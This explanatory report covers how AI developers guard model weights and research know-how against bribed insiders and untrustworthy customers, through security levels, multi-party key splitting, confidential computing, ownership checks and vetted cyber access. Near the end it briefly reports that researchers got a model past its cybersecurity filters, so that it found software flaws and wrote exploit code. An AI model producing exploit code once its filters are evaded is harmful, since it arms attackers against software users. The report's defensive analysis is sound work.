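At level 3 the developer also reduces the number of people worth bribing. RAND would let at most 20 people make full copies, and several people would have to approve each copy. The developer checks every employee's background, screens those with access to the weights again every six months, and trains staff to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

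At level 4, the developer builds the limit on outgoing data into the hardware, for example with cables too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time, so an insider cannot remove the limit by changing the software. One or two people cannot physically reach the machines without further approval. The developer delays changes to the code that handles the weights by at least 24 hours, so colleagues have time to notice malicious ones. It vets its investors and occasionally tests employees' integrity. It also tells staff how to contact the FBI if they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior executive, which is one of the few measures aimed at corrupt leadership.

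At level 5, nobody works with the system alone. The weights stay on a completely isolated network except for production use, and at most 50 gigabytes of data may leave that network each month. Staff who handle sensitive material get physical protection and counterintelligence support, which makes them harder to extort. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably need help from national security agencies.

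The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to a few dozen at most, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The case for both measures seems strong against bribery. Restricting access leaves a buyer fewer people to approach, and a limit on outgoing data works even if the company doesn't know who took the money. Much of the burden would fall on researchers, because, as RAND acknowledges, many existing workflows require full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging and for studying how models work inside.

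### Why know-how is harder to lock up

Limiting outgoing data works because the weights are so large, but know-how can be small enough to remember. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study published in July, applies the same framework to the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Based on a workshop in May 2025 and follow-up work with 20 experts, it lists 44 methods of obtaining such knowledge, in the same nine categories. Six of the methods are new, including drawing people out in conversation, looking over their shoulders and approaching former employees.

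A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but a training method may exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who devised it. Many engineers need to know a method to use it. Some of the most valuable ideas are also the simplest. Participants in the workshop said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Every employee who changes jobs also takes knowledge along, so a rival can sometimes get it by hiring people instead of bribing them.

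Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the knowledge so that no single insider has all of it. Their five levels correspond to the same five classes of attacker and build on the levels for weights. Level 1 adds little beyond ordinary computer security. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it. At level 3, the company divides this research into formal compartments, labels documents and uses software to look for unusual staff behaviour. At level 4, encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee should be able to reach only one. The company also restricts foreign travel, and it requires staff to take holidays because irregularities may surface while they are away. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments or work on them remotely, and some staff may live on site.

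Such rules could slow down the research they protect, because researchers often need to combine ideas from different areas. The experts mostly agreed that strong protection is expensive, but disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets justify it.

The value of stolen know-how depends on the buyer. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a good idea can replace many chips. But the buyer still needs chips, data and engineers to use it. A rival developer has those and might pay more for a training method than for a finished model, because it can reuse the method in every new model. A political faction that wants to run a model immediately would find the method much less useful.

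### Insiders who took or sold secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In early 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The government said 105 of the documents held trade secrets about the chips and supercomputers that train large language models, Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports. He faced up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count, according to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026).

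Ding seems to have been rewarded with career opportunities rather than a fee for the files. Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024) reports that, according to prosecutors, a Chinese technology company offered him the post of chief technology officer within weeks of the first thefts, and he also founded his own AI company. According to the indictment, the job offer included a salary of about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. An employer that looks only for unexplained cash would miss this kind of reward. Google did not learn until three days after Ding resigned that he had presented himself as a chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing.

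The charges in a second Google case are still unproven. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that two former Google engineers and the husband of one of them were indicted for allegedly stealing trade secrets about the design of a phone chip. The Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets* (2026) alleges that a personal device linked to one defendant was used in Iran to open photographs of another company's trade secrets. Limiting outgoing network traffic doesn't prevent people from photographing secrets, though a terabyte of weights can't practically be copied that way.

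The amounts offered or paid to insiders at other technology companies vary enormously. In 2020 a Russian man offered a Tesla employee $1 million to plant malicious software at the company's factory in Nevada. The employee told Tesla, which called in the FBI. In 2025 criminals bribed overseas support staff to copy data on nearly 70,000 customers of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, and then demanded $20 million from the company. That same year Brazilian police arrested an employee of C&M Software, which connects banks to the country's payment system. They said he had sold his login for less than $3,000, and thieves used it to take more than $100 million. The price an employee accepts can evidently have little to do with what the access is worth to the buyer.

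None of these cases is a documented sale of frontier weights. That is only mildly reassuring, because neither the buyer nor the seller would have a reason to reveal one. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public.

### What developers say about their own security

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had more than 100 security controls in place for its new model, Claude Opus 4, under a standard it called AI Safety Level 3. One control required two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limited outgoing network traffic and, like RAND's limit, relied on the size of the weights.

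Anthropic's standard was also numbered 3, but it was not the same as RAND's level 3. Anthropic's policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights. A buyer would most want to bribe those people, and RAND designed level 3 to stop them. Anthropic's controls might still have caught a bribed employee, but the company did not promise that they would.

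Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, uses RAND's levels in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends about level 2 for models that could substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, and about level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These recommendations do not describe the company's current security.

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had blocked outgoing internet connections unless staff specifically approved them, restricted information about sensitive projects to the people working on them, and installed fingerprint checks at some doors. These measures resemble parts of RAND's level 3 for weights and for know-how, but a list of measures does not show how well they work together.

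The December 2026 press report mentioned in the first section put OpenAI and Anthropic at about RAND's level 3 or slightly below. The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters a great deal for bribery, because level 2 has no defences designed for insiders.

Outsiders cannot tell from the published measures whether a lab could stop an insider from selling its weights, because the most important details are usually missing. Anthropic's 2025 announcement, for example, gave no figure for its limit on outgoing traffic. A bribed employee would need almost three years to send out a one-terabyte model at one gigabyte a day, but less than a day at one gigabyte a minute.

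## Multi-party authorisation

Even a developer with a strict limit on outgoing data needs someone who can lift it, for example to copy the weights to a new data centre. A buyer could bribe that person. Multi-party authorisation makes this harder by requiring several people to approve an action. A complete rule specifies the action, who may approve it and how many approvals it needs, and it stops anyone from acting on their own approval alone. Under a "2 of 3" rule, any two of three named people can approve the action.

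### Procedures, software and cryptography

The weakest form of multi-party authorisation is a policy with no technical enforcement. A company may require two managers to sign before an engineer copies a model, but the engineer's login works without the signatures. The policy still gives honest staff a reason to refuse unsigned requests and makes violations easy to recognise afterwards.

The system that stores the weights can enforce the rule by blocking any copy that lacks a required approval. AWS sells a general version of this to its cloud customers, who choose how many members of a named team must approve a request within a set time. The weak point is the software's administrator, who does not need a colleague's approval if they can edit the list of approvers or switch off the check. RAND therefore recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no command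 that forces a change through and no other way to reach the files.

Cryptography reduces the need to trust the administrator. The developer encrypts the weights and divides the key among several custodians, so that no custodian can decrypt them alone. If nobody has kept a complete copy of the key, no administrator can override the custodians. However, this only controls actions that need a key, such as an engineer decrypting a file, so it can't stop a chief executive from signing a contract.

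### From railway safes to nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons made the two-person rule famous, but the idea is older. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history published by the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, traces it back to at least 1855, when three firms sent gold worth £12,000 from London to Paris in safes with two locks. The railway company kept the keys apart so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Edward Ager, a career criminal, robbed the safes anyway. A railway employee gave him a wax impression of one key, and he found the other in an unlocked cupboard and copied it.

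In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered technical controls on the American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, wanted locks that would guard against unauthorised use by American or allied troops, seizure by a foreign power, and a lone "psychotic". Wiesner described a German airfield where the only sign of American control over an armed aircraft was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*. When crews reset the codes on some of the new locks, one person entered half of the code and a colleague entered the rest.

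In American missile silos, two officers must turn separate keys at nearly the same time, and the keys are too far apart for one person to reach both (*Two-man rule*, The President and the Bomb). An approver who doesn't understand the request adds little security. The US Air Force also requires both people to know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

A similar Soviet rule may have prevented a nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the submarine B-59. Its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. He needed the agreement of two other officers, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

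The American two-person rule for nuclear weapons has never applied to the president, who can order a launch alone, but it covers every level below. Companies that adopt the rule also tend not to apply it to the person at the top.

### How secret sharing splits a key

The simplest way to divide a key is to cut it in half, but a buyer who bribes one custodian then has much less of the key left to guess, and losing either half makes the key useless. In 1979 George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently found a better method, called secret sharing. *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that the problem of controlling nuclear weapons helped inspire this field.

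Shamir's method needs only school algebra. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, picks a random slope, here 3, for the line y = 7 + 3x. The secret is the height of the line at x = 0, and each custodian receives the height at a different point. The arithmetic is modulo 11, so numbers start again from 0 after 10, as the hours on a clock start again after 12.

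| Custodian | x | 7 + 3x | Share, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Carla | 3 | 16 | 5 |

Any two shares determine the line. From Ben's point to Carla's, the line rises from 2 to 5 in one step, so its slope is 3. Going back two steps from Ben's point gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. From Ana's point to Ben's, the change is 2 − 10 = −8, which is also 3 modulo 11, and going back one step from Ana's point gives 10 − 3 = 7. From Ana's point to Carla's, the change is −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, which again gives a slope of 3 and leads back to 7.

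One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. Ana knows that the line has height 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9, and so on. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 remain equally likely, however much computing power Ana has.

For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer uses a parabola instead of a line, because it takes three points to determine a parabola. A real scheme replaces 11 with a prime nearly 80 digits long. The custodians share only the short key that decrypts the terabytes of weights.

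The method can also give some people more say than others. *Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of a weapon that two cabinet ministers could arm together, or three generals, or one minister and two generals. Each minister holds a point on a line, and each general holds a point on a plane that contains the line.

The dealer is a weakness because whoever creates the key could keep a copy. Designers of sensors for monitoring a nuclear test ban faced a similar problem, since neither side trusted the other with the keys. They had the sensor generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. To rule out hidden functions, one side could build several devices and let the other take some of them apart. A developer could do much the same with the device that creates and splits its key.

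### The bribery arithmetic

Suppose a buyer has a 5% chance of corrupting a lone custodian, and that adding custodians leaves each one's chance at 5%, independent of the others. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the buyer must corrupt at least two. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of corrupting exactly two custodians is 3 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.71%. Adding the 0.01% chance of corrupting all three gives a total failure rate of about 0.7%. The same method gives about 0.12% for a 3-of-5 rule.

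Real custodians are not fully independent. If there is also a 2% chance that a shared cause, such as an order from the owner, sways all of them, the 3-of-5 rule fails about 2.1% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so recruiting more custodians of the same kind would hardly help. Halving the shared risk would cut the total to about 1.1%.

| Chance of corrupting each custodian | One custodian | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5, with a 2% shared cause |
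|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.7% | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 69% |

These rules can backfire, as the bottom row shows. A buyer who is more likely than not to corrupt each custodian has a better chance against five custodians than against one, because the buyer can succeed even if two refuse. Multi-party authorisation therefore works best when combined with measures that make each custodian hard to bribe, such as background checks.

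The number of people who may approve also matters. RAND would allow 20 people to make full copies. If any two of them could authorise a copy, and each had a 5% chance of being corruptible, there would be a 26% chance that at least two were corruptible. A rule that lets any colleague act as the second approver is much weaker than one that names three custodians.

These figures leave out the buyer's risk of exposure. If each custodian has a 5% chance of agreeing, a buyer who approaches five should expect four or five refusals, and a single report to the security team could end the attempt.

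A strict rule can also block legitimate work. If each custodian is unreachable 5% of the time, a 3-of-5 rule stops a proper request about 0.12% of the time, but a rule that requires all five stops it 23% of the time.

### Decisions it can guard

Four decisions could give a buyer unusual power over a model. Each suits a different form of the rule.

| Decision | Form that fits | What the approvers must judge |
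|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights out | Cryptography, with a divided key | Where the copy is going and who will control it |
| Changing a deployed model | Software or cryptography; the servers load only a version that several people have signed | How the new version behaves differently, and for whose benefit |
| Giving a customer a version with fewer safeguards | Software; the account setting needs several approvals | Who the customer is and why it needs the version |
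| Making an unusually large or exclusive sale | Procedure, usually a vote of the board | Whether the buyer gains a power that others lack |

Copying the weights is the easiest action to define. RAND recommends that the people who approve each full copy include a senior executive, such as the head of information security. The approvers should also fix the number of copies in advance and record each one.

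Without ever receiving the weights, a buyer could pay an insider to alter a deployed model so that it quietly favours the buyer. Nobody can read such a change directly from the weights, so the approvers would depend on tests of the new version and records of its training to notice it.

Anthropic already gives some customers models without the automatic filters that normally restrict answers. Its staff vet these customers by hand, assessing their legitimacy, security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. A sensible multi-party rule for such cases would require an approver outside the sales team who earns nothing from the deal.

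Sales are the hardest to guard, because a contract needs no cryptographic key and the company has to decide how large a sale must be to need more than one approver. A buyer could stay below that threshold by splitting one big order into several small ones, so the threshold should apply to everything that one owner buys, including through subsidiaries.

### What developers have adopted

Anthropic has recommended multi-party authorisation since 2023. Its *Frontier Model Security* describes a design in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Employees have to ask a co-worker for time-limited access and give a business reason. Anthropic argued that even small AI companies could afford this.

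In May 2025, Anthropic announced an automated, software form of the two-person rule for its weights. An employee seeking access must also use a physical security key and give a reason, and the permission expires automatically. Some changes to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems need additional reviews. Partners that host the models must have several people review code and must control who can approve access. The control had gaps in 2025, since Anthropic listed "exceptions and bypasses" among the things it still had to reduce.

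Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine code changes. An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, but a trick that fools one copy of a model will probably fool every copy, so a second copy should not count as an independent approver.

Of the two RAND levels that Google DeepMind recommends for its riskier models, level 4 includes multi-party approval but level 2 does not.

Rules for a company's leaders are less developed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate research, every frontier developer should restrict insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not, but it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying insider behaviour.

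Anthropic already requires two bodies to approve some of the risk reports it publishes on its models. When the company justifies going ahead partly by how little a model adds to existing risks, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says that since April 2026 the trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. These powers concern reports, so they do not stop an executive from copying a model.

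### Protecting weights while they run

While a model runs, an ordinary machine holds the decrypted weights in memory, where an administrator could copy them without the custodians' approval, however well the custodians guard the key. This weakness is permanent for a model that serves the public, because such a model runs all day on many machines.

Confidential computing, the technique behind the sealed chips described in the first section, reduces it and can work with a divided key. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it. Each custodian, or software acting for them, checks that the fingerprint matches the approved one, then sends a key share that only that chip can read. The chip combines the shares, so no person ever holds the whole key. It then decrypts the weights inside the sealed area and begins to answer requests.

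The custodians then approve a program instead of trusting a person. They can check the program once and let thousands of machines run it, which is far more practical than approving every restart.

But the approved program determines what leaves the sealed area, so the custodians need reviewers who can spot dangerous programs. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight on request. It looks harmless, but anyone who runs it often enough can collect the whole model. The custodians also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could expose everything inside the sealed area. The hardware does not stop a customer from distilling the model through its answers.

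The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not ready for production use. NVIDIA has since published a guide to running models this way, though developers may not be using the products on sale for their most valuable weights.

### How the rule fails in practice

Criminals have defeated two-person control by coercing both people at once. In 1983 an employee helped robbers enter a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow, having told them which two guards held the keys and combinations to the vault. They poured a flammable liquid over the guards and left with about £26 million in gold. In 2004 a gang in Northern Ireland threatened the families of two bank officials who both had keys to a vault, and stole £26.5 million. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the custodians' names secret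 and choosing people who live far apart. Secrecy is harder inside a company, where colleagues need to know whom to ask for approval.

Approvers can also fail without any pressure. *Nuclear Command and Control* concludes that people slack off when they can rely on others. Five approvers who each miss an error one time in ten may therefore all miss it more often than the once in 100,000 times that simple multiplication suggests. In 2007 a US Air Force crew loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto an aircraft by mistake and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Staff should have caught the error at several points, but the schedule was out of date, ground crew didn't look through the glass portholes at the warheads, nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing that carried the live missiles. The warheads were missing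 for 36 hours.

An engineer who approves 30 routine requests a week could easily fall into the same habit. Time limits on access make this worse because they generate more requests. The nuclear industry's remedies include surprise inspections and, on the advice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, having the members of a two-person team swap roles. A developer could also test approvers with false requests that a careful approver should reject.

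Any rule that slows work creates pressure to bypass it. According to the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, the US Strategic Air Command disliked the new launch codes so much that it kept them set to eight zeros until 1977, although others say this applied to only one of the codes. Biological laboratories openly resisted the two-person rule. A US Defense Department advisory panel reported in 2009 that the rule could help against insiders but was expensive, endangered the second person and lowered morale by treating everyone as a suspect. AI researchers, who like biologists often come from universities, might well react the same way to a rule that covered their daily work, which is a good reason to reserve it for rare and serious decisions.

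If one person can override the approval rules in an emergency, a buyer needs to bribe only that person. Yet a company can't wait for three approvals while an attacker is inside its network. One solution is to let any single person on duty switch a model off or cut its connection, but always require several people to copy it or loosen its safeguards. Nuclear planners feared that an attack might kill everyone with authority to use the weapons, so they let various groups of officials act jointly rather than giving one person a master key. At level 5, RAND rules out alternative ways to recover a key, so a developer that lost too many shares of the key would also lose the copy of its weights that the key protects.

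The most serious weakness is that the approvers may share a superior. Three vice-presidents who depend on the same chief executive for their jobs may act as a single approver. Forethought wants security that holds even against senior executives, though it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards before trying to seize power. A new owner could get around the approvers even more easily, by replacing the custodians with loyal ones or ordering the existing ones to hand over their key shares, which presumably belong to the company.

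### Key-holders outside the company

An obvious remedy is to give some of the shares to parties the company can't dismiss, such as an independent trust, an auditor or a public body. Governments have divided control between institutions before. In 1946 the United States put nuclear research under a civilian commission, so the military could not develop nuclear weapons by itself. In 1963 Canada accepted American warheads for its missiles under dual-key control, which required both governments to agree before anyone could fire them.

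Whether outsiders have any real power depends on how the key is divided. If they hold two shares under a 3-of-5 rule, the three insiders can ignore them. If they hold three, they can block the company but can also decrypt the weights without it. A better design makes the key the sum of two numbers, as banks do with some cash-machine keys, and splits one number among insiders and the other among outsiders. In the earlier example, where the key is 7, the insiders' number could be 4 and the outsiders' 3. Each group could apply its own 2-of-3 rule, and neither could recover the key alone.

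Involving outsiders would slow the company down. They would have to be available at night and during holidays, and they would need enough technical knowledge and confidential information to judge a request. Thieves could also bribe or hack them. If the company pays them, they may hesitate to refuse its requests. A government agency would not depend on the company's money, but a share would give the government a veto over a private company's models, which it might use to win concessions. Limiting the outsiders to rare actions, such as sending the weights to a new site or approving a new program for the sealed chips, would avoid most of the delay.

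The arrangement also has to cover every copy of the weights. They exist unencrypted during training, and even one forgotten unencrypted backup would let someone use them without the outsiders' key shares. Someone independent would therefore have to inspect the company's systems as well as hold a key share.

Outside key-holders protect only the models whose keys they share. A new owner could respect the agreement for existing models and train the next one without it. Forethought recommends that governments require such safeguards through procurement terms, regulation and legislation. A new owner could not cancel these requirements, but a government that wanted the model for itself could decline to enforce them.

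## Who the customer is: identity, ownership and nationality checks on API access

A buyer with an API account never handles the weights, so the people who hold the keys to the weights never get a request they could refuse. The developer's best chance to turn such a buyer away is before opening the account. It can ask who will hold the account, who owns that customer, what nationality the users are and what they want the model for. Developers differ in how thoroughly they ask. In June 2026 Anthropic had to switch off two models for everyone because it could not tell which of its users were foreign.

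### Four separate questions

Suppose a software company in Singapore applies for API access. A Singaporean director signs the form, a company in Shenzhen owns 80% of the shares, an Indian engineer will send most of the requests, and the stated purpose is a chatbot for online shops. All of this may be true, but a seller who checks only the director's passport will not know who owns the company, who will send the requests or what they are for.

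| What the seller asks | Usual evidence | What a true answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the account? | Phone number, payment card, photo ID and selfie; for a company, its registration number | Who else sends requests through the account |
| Who owns the customer? | Company registers, shareholder lists, the customer's own declaration | Who controls the customer without owning most of it |
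| What nationality is the user? | Passport or residence permit | Whom the user works for |
| What is the access for? | A description of the work, professional certificates, references | What the user will do after approval |

Identity is the easiest to check, because software can compare a face with an ID photo within minutes. Tracing owners takes research, and some countries keep no public record of who ultimately owns a company. Nationality is less simple than it looks, because it depends on a legal definition. Purpose concerns the future, so a seller can only judge whether the customer's stated purpose is plausible and then monitor what the customer does.

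### What the main developers check

Anthropic's basic checks rely on phone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses. In April 2026 it also began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes Claude as the first major consumer AI service to check identity this closely. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a business must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Many users may never encounter these checks, because Anthropic makes them only in certain cases, such as when a user wants particular capabilities.

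OpenAI also refuses customers in countries such as China and Russia, but it did not require ID when Anthropic introduced its policy, The Information reported. OpenAI does verify the identity of individuals who want its more permissive cybersecurity features. Google offers its AI services in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Google has conceded that sophisticated users can get around geographical limits.

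The developers disagree most about ownership. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are subject to control from countries where it does not sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) applies the bar to firms more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such countries. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services* reports that the bar also affects customers who reach Claude through another company's cloud. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can force a company to share data or help the intelligence services, whatever its managers want, and that it feared subsidiaries would distil its models.

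OpenAI and Google pay more attention to where a customer is. Both confirmed to the Financial Times that they serve Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (July 2026). The sales are legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is disputing its listing in court. OpenAI argued that nationality alone should not decide access, and said it sells to Chinese-owned companies only where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would deny Chinese companies the most advanced models wherever they log in from.

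In June 2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation. Its monitoring evidently worked, but only after those users had collected some answers. Anthropic's ban takes effect earlier, but it also shuts out subsidiaries that would only have built chatbots for shops, and Anthropic can no longer observe any that return under another name.

A developer may know little about customers who reach its model through a cloud company, so Anthropic makes cloud customers also apply to it directly for its most sensitive capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the customer's administrator links the cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal and proves that they control the account. On one Google service, the customer must also agree to share data with Anthropic. Botcrawl reports that OpenAI may also limit its more permissive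 cyber models on other companies' platforms, where it knows less about the user and their purpose.

### Hard cases for the ownership rule

If the Shenzhen company cut its stake in the Singapore firm from 80% to 49%, the stake would fall below Anthropic's ownership threshold, but the arrangement might still break the rule. Anthropic bars companies that are subject to control from an unsupported country, and majority ownership is only one example of control. The Shenzhen company would probably still win every vote if thousands of small investors held the other 51%. A single Singaporean founder with that 51% could outvote it, unless a side agreement gave the Shenzhen company a veto or the right to appoint the managers. Such an agreement would not appear on a shareholder list.

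Chains of companies cause a similar problem. Suppose the Shenzhen company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of the Singapore firm. Its economic share of the firm is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, yet it can outvote everyone else at both levels. Anthropic's announcement covers indirect ownership but gives no method for calculating it. A seller that multiplied the percentages would accept this customer, so the broader test of control matters more than the 50% figure.

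An investment fund can completely hide who owns a firm. Suppose a Caribbean-registered fund owns 70% of the firm, and a Chinese state company supplied most of the fund's money. The company register lists only the fund, and the name, address and registration number that Anthropic requests for business verification do not reveal the investors either. Even a full list of investors might not show who controls the firm, because investors in such funds often leave decisions to a manager. A seller could refuse every company that will not name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, but this would turn away honest companies whose backers want privacy, and the seller would still have to verify the names.

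A contractor can fully satisfy the ownership rule while working for the Shenzhen company. For example, a freelance programmer in Singapore could open an account with her own passport and use Claude to write code for it. Her identity is real and she has no parent company, so only her requests might reveal the client. The client gets her finished code but cannot direct the model itself, which limits the harm as long as she works alone. If she let the client's staff use her account, she would in effect be reselling access, which resellers do on a large scale.

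### Vetted access to the strongest capabilities

Developers usually serve any customer they have no reason to refuse, but for a few dangerous capabilities they serve only customers they have approved. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released on 9 June 2026, are the same underlying model. Fable is for general use and has automatic filters that block risky cybersecurity work. Mythos has fewer filters, and Anthropic released it only to selected organisations, so a customer needs approval to get the model's full hacking ability.

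Anthropic started this arrangement in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. In June it announced about 150 more, based in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the main criterion is how much damage a successful attack on the organisation's software could do. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet its security requirements.

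Since October 2026 security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing programs that exploit flaws | Organisations | 75 |
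| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 |

Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants for the two higher levels must declare that they carry out background checks on staff, among other precautions. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public register, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

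A small security-testing company without recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. These requirements would stop an impostor who needs access quickly, but a buyer could meet them by running a real testing company for a year, or by buying an established one, whose name would still match its certificates. Anthropic also requires customers to let it retain their data, though it exempts some organisations. This gives Anthropic a second chance to notice such a buyer.

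The programme also covers work for clients, which the ownership rule does not settle. Approved organisations may use the model only for their own security unless Anthropic separately approves a service for clients. In such a service, the client usually receives work that the organisation's staff have reviewed and never sends requests to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) applies the same idea to software products. A customer's program can request and receive a correction to its own code but cannot request an attack. This allows far more customers to benefit from the model while few can direct it.

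OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, but only organisations can apply for Daybreak Red. OpenAI's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval. OpenAI tells customers that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access, and it forbids them to resell access or extend it to outsiders.

Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to life scientists through a separate verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It had earlier planned to give selected biologists a version of Fable 5 with the cyber filters but without the biology and chemistry filters, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported. Removing only the filters that block a customer's work limits the damage if Anthropic has misjudged the customer.

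Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that they were a handful of people in a private chat group, one of whom worked as a contractor for Anthropic. According to the report, they guessed where the model was using information hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training start-up, and then used the model continuously, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its own core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The group did not have to pass a customer check because it came in through a supplier.

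David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports his view. If 2,000 people have access and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. At the same rate, the chance is 2.5% for one organisation with 25 users and 92% across 100 such organisations. Limits on users per organisation therefore help only while there are few organisations, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced cyber capabilities.

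### The June 2026 directive

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to cut off foreign users three days after Anthropic released the two models, and it took effect immediately. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply.

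The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable's filters and make it identify flaws in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution* reports that officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. Anthropic says nobody told it why officials wanted a pause. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control agency BIS, later told a congressional hearing that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026).

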